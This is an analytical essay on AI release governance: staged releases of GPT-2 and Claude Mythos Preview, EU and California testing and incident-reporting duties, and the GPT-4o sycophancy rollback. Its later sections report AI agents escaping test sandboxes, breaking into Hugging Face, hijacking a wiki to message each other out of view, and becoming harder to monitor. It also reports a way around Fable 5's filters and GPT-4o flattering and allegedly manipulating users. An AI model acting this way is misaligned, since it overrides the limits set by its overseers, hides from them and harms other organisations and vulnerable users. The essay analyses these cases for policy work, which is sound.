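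Tests sometimes reveal things their designers were not looking for. When Wang, Shi and colleagues asked models to reproduce known flaws, the models accidentally triggered 10 previously unknown ones. But the researchers had software that detected many kinds of crashes. No comparable detector exists for harm in general, so a tester could see a model do something dangerous and fail to recognise the danger.

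### Lighter and heavier testing in the EU

The EU already combines cheap and expensive testing in the safety and security chapter of its *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties on systemic risk. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, describes the code as voluntary and confirms that it is an adequate way to comply.

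Developers who sign the code run "lighter-touch" evaluations, such as automated tests, at points they have set in advance, for example after a certain amount of training or when more people get access. Worrying results lead to broader or deeper testing, but developers must do a full assessment before release even if the results are good. The lighter tests therefore serve mainly as an early warning and save less money than the screen in the example.

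In the full assessment, the developer must try at least as hard to bring out a model's abilities as the people likely to misuse it would. The code suggests giving testers at least 20 working days for most risks. Qualified outside evaluators must normally take part. The developer must also leave a safety margin in case the tests underestimated the model, and must include open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. Open-ended testing partly makes up for the weakness of specific tests, but it isn't guaranteed to find anything.

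This is a lot to ask of every developer, but the people who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page. With so few companies and such advanced models, skipping the full assessment would save relatively little, and one missed danger could matter a great deal. The balance would change if the same rules covered hundreds of fairly ordinary models.

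The code does reduce the burden for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The developer has to show this separately for each risk, so a model might qualify for biological weapons but not for hacking. Three conditions apply:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
2. The new model scores no higher than the earlier one on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences.
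3. No known difference between the models, such as new tools or weaker safeguards, would materially increase the risk.

A model that qualifies does not need outside evaluators for that risk, and its developer can skip some reporting. This is sensible because a company releasing a smaller, cheaper version of a tested model would probably learn little by repeating every test.

The comparison depends on the quality of the benchmarks, though. Epoch AI found that Claude Mythos Preview was much better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting software flaws, but that many of the benchmarks people first used to compare them were too close to saturation to show the difference. Two models with nearly perfect scores can look equally safe even if one is far more capable. The code tells developers to use state-of-the-art benchmarks and allow for measurement error, which should exclude saturated tests if someone notices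 the saturation in time.

The earlier model may also have had less testing than its role suggests. It must either have passed the full assessment or have been on the market before the code came out in July 2025. If it qualifies by date, the developer only needs to know the model well and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Years of uneventful use are some evidence of safety, but a model released a month before the code would have had little such use.

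If someone later discovers a danger in the earlier model, that model can lose its status as a safe comparison. The developer of the newer model then has six months to find another comparison or complete the work it skipped. People can keep using the newer model in the meantime. Separately, if the discovery seriously undermines the newer model's risk assessment, the developer must update the assessment within a reasonable time.

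## What does releasing a model in stages reveal, and when is it worth the delay?

Tests before release are a poor guide to what people will do with a model. A developer can learn more from a staged release, which means giving the model to a small group first and deciding on wider access after seeing how they use it. Everyone else has to wait, so a stage is worth the delay only if it is likely to reveal something that would change that decision.

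OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Mythos Preview in 2026. Both companies feared misuse, and both eventually gave the public a model about as capable as the one they had held back.

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2 was a language model that could continue a piece of writing for several coherent paragraphs. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, the company worried that people would use it to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or fill social media with abuse. It had built four versions, and at first it published only the smallest. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, describe how the other three followed over nine months:

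| Month in 2019 | Largest version anyone could download | What else OpenAI published |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | A paper on the model |
| May | 355 million | Sample texts from all four versions and a simple detector of machine-written text |
| August | 774 million | A report on the first six months |
| November | 1.5 billion | A better detector and an updated report |

OpenAI gave four research partners early access to the models so they could study the risks. The partners could use the models only for agreed research and had to report to OpenAI every four weeks. They also had to show OpenAI any paper 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, though OpenAI could block publication only on safety grounds.

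Researchers at Cornell University kept the first paragraph or two of a real New York Times article, had GPT-2 write the rest and picked the most readable results. Readers found articles from the 355-million-parameter version credible about 66 percent of the time. The two larger versions scored about 75 percent, close to the score for real articles. In a follow-up without hand-picking, the step from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters made less difference than the step from 355 million to 774 million. This was useful for the November decision because it suggested that the largest version would add little to what people could already do.

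A team at the Middlebury Institute had less comforting results when it trained GPT-2 further on four kinds of extremist writing. The model picked up each ideology fairly quickly, and an existing detector was much worse at recognising its text after the training.

OpenAI watched websites and anonymous forums where people organise disinformation campaigns. It found some talk of misusing GPT-2, mostly from people with little technical skill, but no sign that they had written any code. By May the talk had declined. OpenAI published the largest version based on this evidence and the many harmless uses people had found.

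This evidence had two weaknesses. First, OpenAI admitted that it could not see what governments and skilled criminals were doing, though these groups were the most able to misuse the model. Second, the public had access only to a weaker version than the one OpenAI was deciding whether to release. If a dangerous ability had appeared only at 1.5 billion parameters, watching people use the version half that size would not have revealed it.

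Some researchers complained that OpenAI was exaggerating the danger of GPT-2 to get publicity. Others thought that holding the model back weakened defenders. Zellers and colleagues, who had built a similar text generator called GROVER, found that GROVER was the best detector of its own fake news and argued for releasing such models. OpenAI used the delay to check this, and got better results by training a different kind of model, which cannot write long texts, to recognise GPT-2's output. That detector was right about 95 percent of the time, so defenders did not necessarily need the generator.

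Meanwhile, other people were copying GPT-2. Two Brown University students published a model of similar size in August, partly to prove that it was possible. A student in Munich also planned to publish a copy but decided against it after talking to researchers.

The record cannot settle whether delaying GPT-2's full release was a mistake, because we can't observe what would have happened if OpenAI had published everything in February. GPT-2 may have been fairly harmless from the start, or the delay may have given people time to prepare. The lack of visible misuse fits both explanations equally well. The record does show that the stages produced real research, and that the research influenced the release decision.

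### Claude Mythos Preview and its partners

The second case began with stronger evidence of danger. Early in 2026, Anthropic's staff found that a new model could discover unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers and work out how to exploit them, largely without human help. This ability could help defenders repair software or criminals break into it.

On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave access to 11 large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain important software. Anthropic promised them up to $100 million in free use and gave $4 million to groups that support open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain (*Project Glasswing*, 2026).

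No rule required the restriction. Anthropic stated in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks, that the decision did not come from its Responsible Scaling Policy.

By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated as serious. In a separate search of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model reported 6,202 serious flaws. Security experts had checked 1,752 of these. Anthropic reported that 91 percent of those checked were real and 62 percent were as serious as the model had estimated.

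Repairs were much slower. Open-source maintainers had repaired 75 of the about 530 serious flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, counts 97 confirmed repairs out of 1,596 reports, apparently including minor flaws. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

The most useful thing the stage revealed was probably that volunteers would run out of time to repair the flaws the model found. Testing the model alone can measure how many flaws it finds, but would not have revealed this shortage of time. The shortage also affects the decision about release, because a published list of flaws helps attackers until somebody repairs them. The low number of repairs looks worse than it was, though, because the reports were recent and maintainers normally have 90 days before anyone publishes the details.

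### A stage without a comparison

Two months into the programme, Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence on whether Mythos Preview was such a large advance. It combined about 15 tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit known flaws, and found the model about seven months ahead of the previous trend. The range of uncertainty was wide, from 3 to 13 months. Britain's AI Security Institute had also found the model more capable than earlier ones, in a field that was already improving quickly.

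The evidence on finding flaws was weaker. At 21 organisations, reports of serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but the partners had also received a great deal of free computing and were searching much harder than before. An older model might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms in curl, software that people had already examined with several AI tools.

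The security expert Bruce Schneier, in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. Epoch AI's review supports some of this scepticism about Mythos's ability to find flaws, but not about its ability to exploit them. Schneier also objected that Anthropic withheld the details and expected people to trust it. Withholding details of unrepaired flaws is sensible, but it makes the results hard to check.

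At little extra cost, Anthropic could have given half the partners its previous model for the first two weeks, with the same budget and instructions, and compared the results to measure what the new model added. Without such a comparison, a stage can show that people achieved a lot with a model but not how much they would have achieved anyway.

### Nine weeks to general release

On 22 May, Anthropic said that no company, including itself, had strong enough safeguards to release such a model to the public. On 2 June, in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to the project and said the necessary safeguards did not yet exist. On 9 June, it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public.

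Anthropic said it had been improving the safeguards for months and now considered them robust enough. Separate AI systems, called classifiers, look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to copy the model, and pass both to a weaker model. This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. Approved partners got Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some of these safeguards removed.

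The change of mind may have been justified, since the last tests could have gone well that week. But Anthropic had stated its condition only in general terms, as safeguards strong enough to reliably prevent misuse, so nobody outside the company could tell whether it had met the condition or relaxed it. A regulator that relies on stages would want the developer to specify in writing, before each stage, what result would allow the next.

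Nine weeks of use by partners also did little to test the new hacking filters, which mattered most in June because the safety of the general release depended on them. The partners had used a model without these filters, for work the filters would have blocked, so their experience mainly showed how capable the model was.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the first public problem with the filters. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make the model do some of the security work that the filters were meant to block. On 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic had no quick way to check nationality, so it suspended the model for everyone. It found that weaker models could do the same work, but it tightened the filters anyway, which also blocked a larger number of harmless programming requests. The government lifted the restriction on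 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

The general release was also a stage, since within three days it revealed something that the limited release had not. Anthropic could act on this because the model ran on computers the company controlled, and it would not have had that choice if it had published the weights.

### What do 10,000 uneventful users prove?

Suppose 10,000 people use a model during a stage and none of them causes or suffers serious harm. Let *p* be the chance that any one user would. If the users are independent of each other, the chance of seeing no harm among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Statisticians usually treat a value of *p* as compatible with the data until that chance falls below 5 percent, which happens at about:

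*p* ≈ 3/*n*

If a model causes no serious harm among its first 10,000 users, the true rate of harm could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, a billion users would mean about 300,000 cases of serious harm.

| Users in the stage, with no harm | Highest compatible rate | Cases among a billion users |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300,000 |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 |
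| 100 million | 3 in 100 million | 30 |

These are upper limits, and the true number could be zero. How reassuring they are depends on the harm. Thirty cases among a billion users would be an excellent result if the harm were bad tax advice, but a catastrophe if it were attacks with biological weapons. For the rarest and worst harms, counting incidents during a stage of any practical size can't provide much reassurance on its own.

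The calculation also assumes that the first users resemble the later ones and that somebody notices when harm occurs. Selected partners will almost always differ from later users because the developer chooses them. Suppose one person in 10,000 would use a model to break into other people's computers. A billion users would include 100,000 such people, but a careful developer would try to have none among its partners. If it succeeded, it would see no misuse during that stage, whether the model was useless to criminals or helped them greatly.

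Partners can still reveal what a model can do. A bank searching its own software for flaws does much the same work as a thief searching for flaws to exploit, so Project Glasswing provided good evidence of ability but very little evidence of intent.

A developer can partly fill the gap by paying people to act like attackers. Before it released Fable 5, Anthropic offered rewards for ways around the safeguards. More than 1,000 hours of attempts produced no universal method, meaning one that unlocks a wide range of harmful requests. If each hour were an independent attempt, the success rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 hours by the same formula, or one universal method every 330 hours or so. Criminals who expect to make money could easily spend longer than that. Britain's AI Security Institute had made some progress towards such a method in a short trial.

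### Is a stage worth its cost?

A stage can be worthwhile even if it misses some dangers. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that a model is dangerous. Releasing it brings a benefit of 5 either way, but a dangerous model also does harm of 100. A stage subtracts 1 from the net benefit, mainly because of delay, and reveals 80 percent of dangerous models, which the developer then withholds.

| Choice | If the model is safe (90%) | If the model is dangerous (10%) | Expected value |
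|---|---|---|---|
| Release now | 5 | −95 | −5 |
| Withhold for good | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stage, then decide | 4 | −1 if the stage reveals it, −96 if not | 1.6 |

Staged release is the best choice here because it keeps most of the benefit of safe models and avoids most of the harm from dangerous ones. If it revealed fewer than about 63 percent of dangerous models, its expected value would be negative and withholding would be better.

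This minimum affects how many users a stage needs. If a dangerous model seriously harms one user in 10,000, a stage with 10,000 users has a 63 percent chance of revealing at least one case, which is barely enough. An 80 percent chance would take about 16,000 users. A stage with 50 users would almost certainly reveal no cases of harm, so it would have to rely on experts who know what to look for.

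The starting estimate of 10 percent is exactly what a regulator lacks for a new model. Fortunately, the answer does not depend much on it. With the other numbers unchanged, the stage is the best choice if the chance of danger is anywhere between about 1.3 and 16.7 percent:

| Chance that the model is dangerous | Release now | Stage, then decide | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 3.8 | Release now |
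| 5% | 0 | 2.8 | Stage |
| 10% | −5 | 1.6 | Stage |
| 20% | −15 | −0.8 | Withhold |

People whose estimates of a model's danger differ by a factor of ten could still agree to release it in stages. A stage wastes time if the danger is below that range and is too weak a safeguard if the danger is above it.

The example also assumes that the stage never stops a safe model. If it stopped 20 percent of safe models, its value would fall from 1.6 to 0.7, and at about 36 percent it would be no better than withholding every model.

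The assumption that nothing bad happens during the stage is more doubtful. Fortune (2026) reported that unauthorised users had apparently gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that in 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only as a hosted service, and that somebody leaked the weights 12 days later. A leak defeats the purpose of a stage, because the public gets even the models that the stage would have stopped. In the example, the stage loses its advantage over withholding if the chance of a leak is more than about 21 percent.

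Solaiman and colleagues noticed that more partners make a leak more likely. If each of 50 partners had a 1 percent chance of leaking the weights, the chance of at least one leak would be about 39 percent. If each had a 0.1 percent chance, the chance of at least one leak would be only about 18 percent even with 200 partners. The problem is much smaller when the developer keeps the weights and lets partners use the model remotely, since it can cut off an intruder.

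### The value of keeping a choice open

The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher analysed the same kind of decision in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974). They considered whether to develop a piece of wilderness without knowing how much people would later value it. A government that preserves the land can still build on it later, but once it builds, it cannot restore the wilderness. Arrow and Fisher concluded that preserving the land has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, because the later decision can use better information. This is true even for someone who cares only about the average outcome and does not mind risk.

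In the example, a developer that had to make a final decision immediately would withhold the model and get 0. If it could first learn from a stage, its expected payoff would be 2.6, before subtracting 1 for the stage itself. The difference between 2.6 and 0 is the quasi-option value, and the stage is worthwhile because that value is greater than 1.

Delaying release has quasi-option value only if the harm would be hard to undo and new information will arrive that could change the decision. If a developer intends to release the model whatever it learns, the delay has no such value, though it may still give other people time to prepare.

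In Arrow and Fisher's argument, the government also learns by waiting. A developer that withholds a model learns rather little, because much of the information comes from people using it. If use is the only source of information, the argument no longer clearly favours waiting. Releasing the model to a small group first is a reasonable compromise, since it produces some of the information while putting fewer people at risk.

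Two newer economic models apply similar reasoning to AI. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024), Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman model firms in many industries choosing between an old technology and a new one that improves faster. The new one may cause a disaster, after which some firms could not switch back. The longer it goes without a disaster, the safer it looks. Under these assumptions, society should adopt it gradually, usually slowly at first and faster later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly.

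Firms in this economic model adopt the technology too quickly because they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every industry helps, but it generally cannot achieve the best result because the damage differs by industry. This suggests that developers could stage the release of a general-purpose AI model by use as well as by user. For example, a developer might give novelists access before power companies.

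*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles, 2023) models developers who choose how novel to make an algorithm. More novel algorithms have more uncertain effects on other people, but testing can reveal those effects. In the model, requiring tests or official approval is not enough, because a developer that does not pay for the harm still has an incentive to build something too risky. If testing is cheap, combining compulsory tests with liability for harm comes close to the best result, even if the developer could not pay for all the harm from a disaster.

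These results are useful arguments, but they are not evidence about any actual AI model. Both papers assume that people know what kind of harm might occur and can assign probabilities to it, so they address uncertainty rather than ignorance. The results still give a regulator a reason not to let the developer alone decide how long a stage lasts, because the developer bears the cost of the delay but not most of the harm.

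### Who gets to go first?

A private company chose the first users of Mythos Preview. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy research institute IAPS, describes the programme as limiting the model to "a few major technology companies". Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that by May, companies and governments around the world were asking for access. A large bank with early access can repair its systems before criminals get similar tools, while a small bank that has to wait may still be vulnerable when they do.

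There was a decent reason for the choice. Repairing a widely used operating system or browser protects everyone who relies on it, including the small bank's customers. Anthropic estimated that a major attack on most of the partners it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. If places are limited, it makes sense to start with organisations like these. But this reasoning would not justify letting them use the model for their ordinary business, where early access would only give them an advantage over competitors.

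Letting the developer choose who gets early access can also distort what a stage reveals. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) points out that outside auditors may fear losing their access if they publish unflattering results. It proposes that a neutral "staged release board" choose who gets access, which would also make it easier to include people the developer would not have thought of. The board would need good security and would take time to set up.

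Anthropic has moved some way in this direction. It suggested that an independent body might eventually be best placed to do the work, and in October 2026 it opened three levels of access that security professionals can apply for. Anthropic still decides who qualifies. A law could leave that choice with the developer but require it to publish its criteria, explain refusals and let testers publish their findings.

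### Rivals who do not wait

A delay protects people only while nobody else offers a comparable model. Students copied GPT-2 in about six months. In May, five weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Axios reported that outside tests suggested OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber was as good at finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI, which had found the ordinary GPT-5.5 clearly worse than Mythos Preview at exploiting flaws, pointed out that some comparisons had used an early version of Mythos Preview. Anthropic expected many companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months.

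In late June, the cybersecurity agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand warned that AI was making attacks faster and more sophisticated. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) took the warning to mean that nobody could now limit such abilities to well-meaning users.

In the decision example, suppose a rival is about to release an equally dangerous model, so the developer's own release would add harm of only 10 instead of 100. Releasing now is then worth 4 and a staged release only 3.4, so the developer should not wait. If the rival reasons the same way, both release immediately, and the public suffers the full harm because each company correctly thought that its own restraint would make little difference.

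The objection is therefore a stronger argument against relying on voluntary stages than against stages themselves. If a rule binds both companies, the original numbers apply again and the stage is worth the delay. But the rule can only bind companies within the law's reach, and a developer in another country may still publish its weights.

Even a short lead can be valuable if defenders use it. Serious flaws that Mythos Preview found took about two weeks to repair on average, so a lead of several months could allow time for many repairs. The length of a stage should depend on how quickly defenders are working as well as on what the developer has learned about the model. If maintainers have no money or staff for repairs, waiting another month will achieve little.

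### Before anyone outside has access

A model can cause harm before its release, although everything above treats release as the point when danger begins. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) notes that a research model used only inside OpenAI had "the broadest confirmed role" in the break-in. A duty that began at release would not have applied to that model, even though it had already harmed another company.

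Developers have started to add earlier stages. Before Anthropic let its staff use Mythos Preview widely in February 2026, it spent 24 hours checking whether the model might damage the company's systems, which it had never done before. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the security research institute IST, reports that the most worrying behaviour appeared only later, while staff were using the model under monitoring. This is unsurprising, because many copies of a model can work in parallel during a 24-hour review, but none can work on anything for longer than a day. Staff use is therefore a separate stage, and the developer should be ready to stop it.

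OpenAI has paused even earlier, during training. In August 2026, according to Constellation Research's *OpenAI*, it stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, while it made its research systems more secure and expanded its monitoring. It also held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it studied smaller ones. This resembles its earlier use of the smaller versions of GPT-2 and has the same weakness, since a small run may not reveal an ability that appears only in a large one.

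A review before a company's staff use a model should focus on different risks from a review before release. A few hundred employees are unlikely to produce the frauds and deepfakes that a billion users would, so the earlier review can largely ignore those harms. But employees may give the model access to the company's code, its computers and the training of the next model, which no customer could do, so the earlier review should concentrate on what the model might do with that access.

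The EU AI Act is unclear about how far it covers models that developers use internally but do not release. Andrš warns companies not to assume that a model is outside the Act because they never release it. Most of the Act's duties for models depend on placing a model on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. However, its preamble treats a developer as having placed its model on the market if the developer uses the model in its own product or service. The preamble makes an exception for models used in purely internal processes that are not essential to serving customers and do not affect people's rights, but adds that models with systemic risk should always be subject to the relevant duties.

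A preamble can help a court interpret the Act but cannot create a duty by itself. A developer that uses a model to write the code behind its chatbot might well be covered, while one that uses it only for experiments has a better case for exemption. California's SB 53 is more explicit, requiring large developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials can therefore learn something about a dangerous model before any customer has it.

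## What does a developer owe after release?

A developer that knows little about a model's risks at release can still commit to monitoring its use, reporting serious incidents, reassessing the risks, correcting faults and, if nothing else works, withdrawing the model. The later steps usually burden the developer more, so under Alexy's second law they need firmer evidence.

A made-up example shows how evidence can build up. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 1 percent chance that its model regularly gives dangerous advice about mixing medicines, so the odds are 1 to 99. A credible complaint from a doctor is five times as likely to arrive if the fault is real. Each complaint therefore multiplies the odds by five:

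| Credible complaints | Odds that the fault is real | Chance | A reasonable response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 99 | 1% | Keep monitoring |
| 1 | 5 to 99 | 5% | Investigate |
| 2 | 25 to 99 | 20% | Warn users and limit medical answers |
| 3 | 125 to 99 | 56% | Withdraw the model until a fix is ready |

A developer should count complaints separately only if they are independent, because three doctors who repeat the same newspaper story have supplied only one piece of evidence. The right response also depends on how bad the harm would be. A single credible report that a model helped someone make a biological weapon could justify restricting the model immediately.

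### Monitoring and reassessment in the EU

The developer of a model with systemic risk has continuing duties under Article 55 of the AI Act to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, release and use, and protect it from theft. The developer must also "keep track of, document and report, without undue delay" relevant information about serious incidents and possible remedies, according to *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, a note by the law firm act legal.

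The article leaves open how a developer should monitor a model and how often it should reassess the risk. The EU's Code of Practice is more specific and suggests collecting complaints from users, paying people who find faults, watching public forums for signs of misuse and analysing usage records in ways that protect privacy. Developers should also give independent evaluators free access to look for problems.

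A developer that signs the code must update its risk report on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. It must update the report sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that its earlier case for the model's safety no longer holds, for example because the model has new tools, people are using it differently, a similar model has caused a serious incident, or researchers have found better ways to test it. New scaffolding that tripled a model's score could therefore lead to a new assessment.

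### What counts as a serious incident?

The law firm DLA Piper (2025) quotes the Act's definition. An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to any of the following:

- a death or serious harm to someone's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

DLA Piper notes that the Act leaves many of these terms vague or undefined. The Commission published draft guidance in 2025, but Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) says this guidance concerned the separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

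Once developers learn that their model was involved in an incident, the code gives them 2 days to send a first report on a disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other serious harm. The deadline is probably longer for a death than for a disruption of infrastructure because a failing power grid can endanger more people every hour, while it may take some time to establish that a model contributed to a death.

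OpenAI seems to interpret the duty narrowly. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had told the AI Office about its agents' break-in at Hugging Face but had filed no report on a May episode involving RubyGems, an online software registry. Independent researchers said OpenAI's agents had tried to exploit a security flaw there. OpenAI said it could not confirm this and that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks.

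In another episode, OpenAI's agents took over a German-language website and used it to send each other messages. Euractiv wrote that OpenAI had not reported this either, but The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* says a Commission spokesperson confirmed receiving a report and would not say when OpenAI had sent it. The date matters because the law requires a report without undue delay and the episode happened in the spring.

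A definition that requires serious harm leaves out most near misses, which can be just as informative. Suppose agents escape from a developer's test environment 80 times and do serious harm once. If the developer reports only serious harm, the regulator has one case to study, and on average about 40 escapes will have happened before it. Requiring a detailed report of every odd event would overwhelm the regulator, but a short list of near misses every three months would take the developer very little work.

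Herbosch and Bastians (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* that the Hugging Face break-in was reportable under the Act, but that future incidents may not be.

### California's narrower duty

In July 2025, China and the EU were the only jurisdictions that required incident reports for general-purpose AI, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025). California began requiring them in January 2026 under SB 53.

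| | EU | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services |
| Main harms covered | Death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of fundamental rights | Death, injury and catastrophic harm |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay", or 2 to 15 days under the code | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury |

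KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's law did not require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in, because nobody was killed or injured and the law excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. This exclusion probably seemed sensible when legislators wrote it, since a test designed to provoke bad behaviour will often succeed. But it makes little sense once the behaviour has spread beyond the test and harmed another company.

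California doesn't require developers to tell the public about an incident, although it requires companies to disclose many data breaches. As a result, KQED points out, nobody knows how often other developers have had similar incidents. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) takes the break-in as evidence that the law should require companies to share more information.

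### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The Commission has been able to enforce the duties for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. Its powers increase roughly in step with the evidence:

1. It can demand documents and information from the developer.
2. If these are insufficient, or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and demand access to it.
3. If the evaluation raises a serious and substantiated concern, it can require the developer to reduce the risk.
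4. Where necessary, it can restrict the model or require the developer to withdraw or recall it.

The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Refusing a request for information is enough for a fine, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). So even when a model's risks are unknown, the Commission can punish its developer for withholding evidence without first proving that the model is dangerous.

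So far the Commission has used only the first of these powers. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported the first requests in late August. The Commission asked some developers of the most advanced models how they prevent model theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. In September, a spokesperson said the Commission could, in extreme cases, "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

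The Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic in October, after agents from both companies broke into other organisations' systems during tests. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

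*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could begin in December 2026 or January 2027. The European Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

An investigation would have to deal with the Act's exemption for research and testing before release. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research, but Stanciuc notes that legal experts have questioned this. The Commission could reasonably argue that they do count, because Article 55 refers to systemic risks from a model's development as well as its use. The argument is stronger for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI already offered to customers, than for the unreleased model that was also involved in the break-in.

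Staffing may limit enforcement more than legal powers do. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports 36 people in the evaluation unit. Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* gives an official figure of over 40 people in the AI safety unit, out of more than 140 in the whole office. If the heavier duties apply to 5 to 15 companies, as those who led the code's drafting assumed, a team of 36 has about two to seven people per company. They can read reports and ask good questions, but they could hardly repeat a full assessment of every new model.

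### Reach, a trigger that becomes measurable later

In October 2025, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre released six studies to help officials apply the Act, including one by Röttger and colleagues on reach, or how widely people use a model.

A fault can do more harm when a model has more users, and monitoring is also more useful then because rare failures usually appear only among many users. A monitoring duty that grows with the number of users can therefore spare a small company until its model has enough users to make rare failures likely. By then, the company will probably have more money to look for them.

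EU law already ties online platforms' duties to their reach. Under the Digital Services Act, the heaviest duties apply to platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Platforms must publish their user numbers every six months, and the heaviest duties start four months after the Commission designates a platform.

A model's users are hard to count because many never deal with its developer. If 10,000 businesses build a model into their products and each has 5,000 customers, the model reaches up to 50 million people, but the developer sees only 10,000 accounts. A developer that publishes the weights may see only the number of downloads, and a single download could be by a student or by a company that serves millions of people.

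A delay of several months would also be too long for some models. When OpenAI changes the model behind ChatGPT, hundreds of millions of people may start using the new version within days. In such cases the developer can forecast the model's reach quite well before release, and a regulator could base the duty on that forecast.

### The GPT-4o update, from release to reversal

OpenAI's withdrawal of an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 shows how quickly a developer can detect and reverse a mistake. These are the main events in OpenAI's own account:

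| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 April | OpenAI begins to give ChatGPT users the update |
| 25 April | OpenAI completes the rollout |
| 27 April | OpenAI decides that the model is too flattering and changes its standing instructions to reduce the problem |
| 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the previous version |
| 29 April | The restoration, which took about 24 hours, ends |
| 2 May | OpenAI publishes a detailed explanation |

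The update had changed how OpenAI trained the model, partly by giving more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People often like agreement, so this probably rewarded flattery. The model did well on OpenAI's usual tests, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update anyway and later called that the wrong decision.

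OpenAI completed the reversal about five days after the first release. It could act quickly because users saw the fault in their own conversations, the previous version was still available, and the model ran on OpenAI's computers. While it prepared the full remedy, OpenAI used the new instructions as a simpler, partial one.

Restoring the previous version fixed only what the update had changed. Several people have since sued OpenAI over harms that they say built up during months of use. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that GPT-4o used what it learned about a man's deteriorating mental state to keep him hooked, and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing into a week. Nobody has proved these allegations in court. If they are true, a few days of user complaints would not have revealed this kind of harm.

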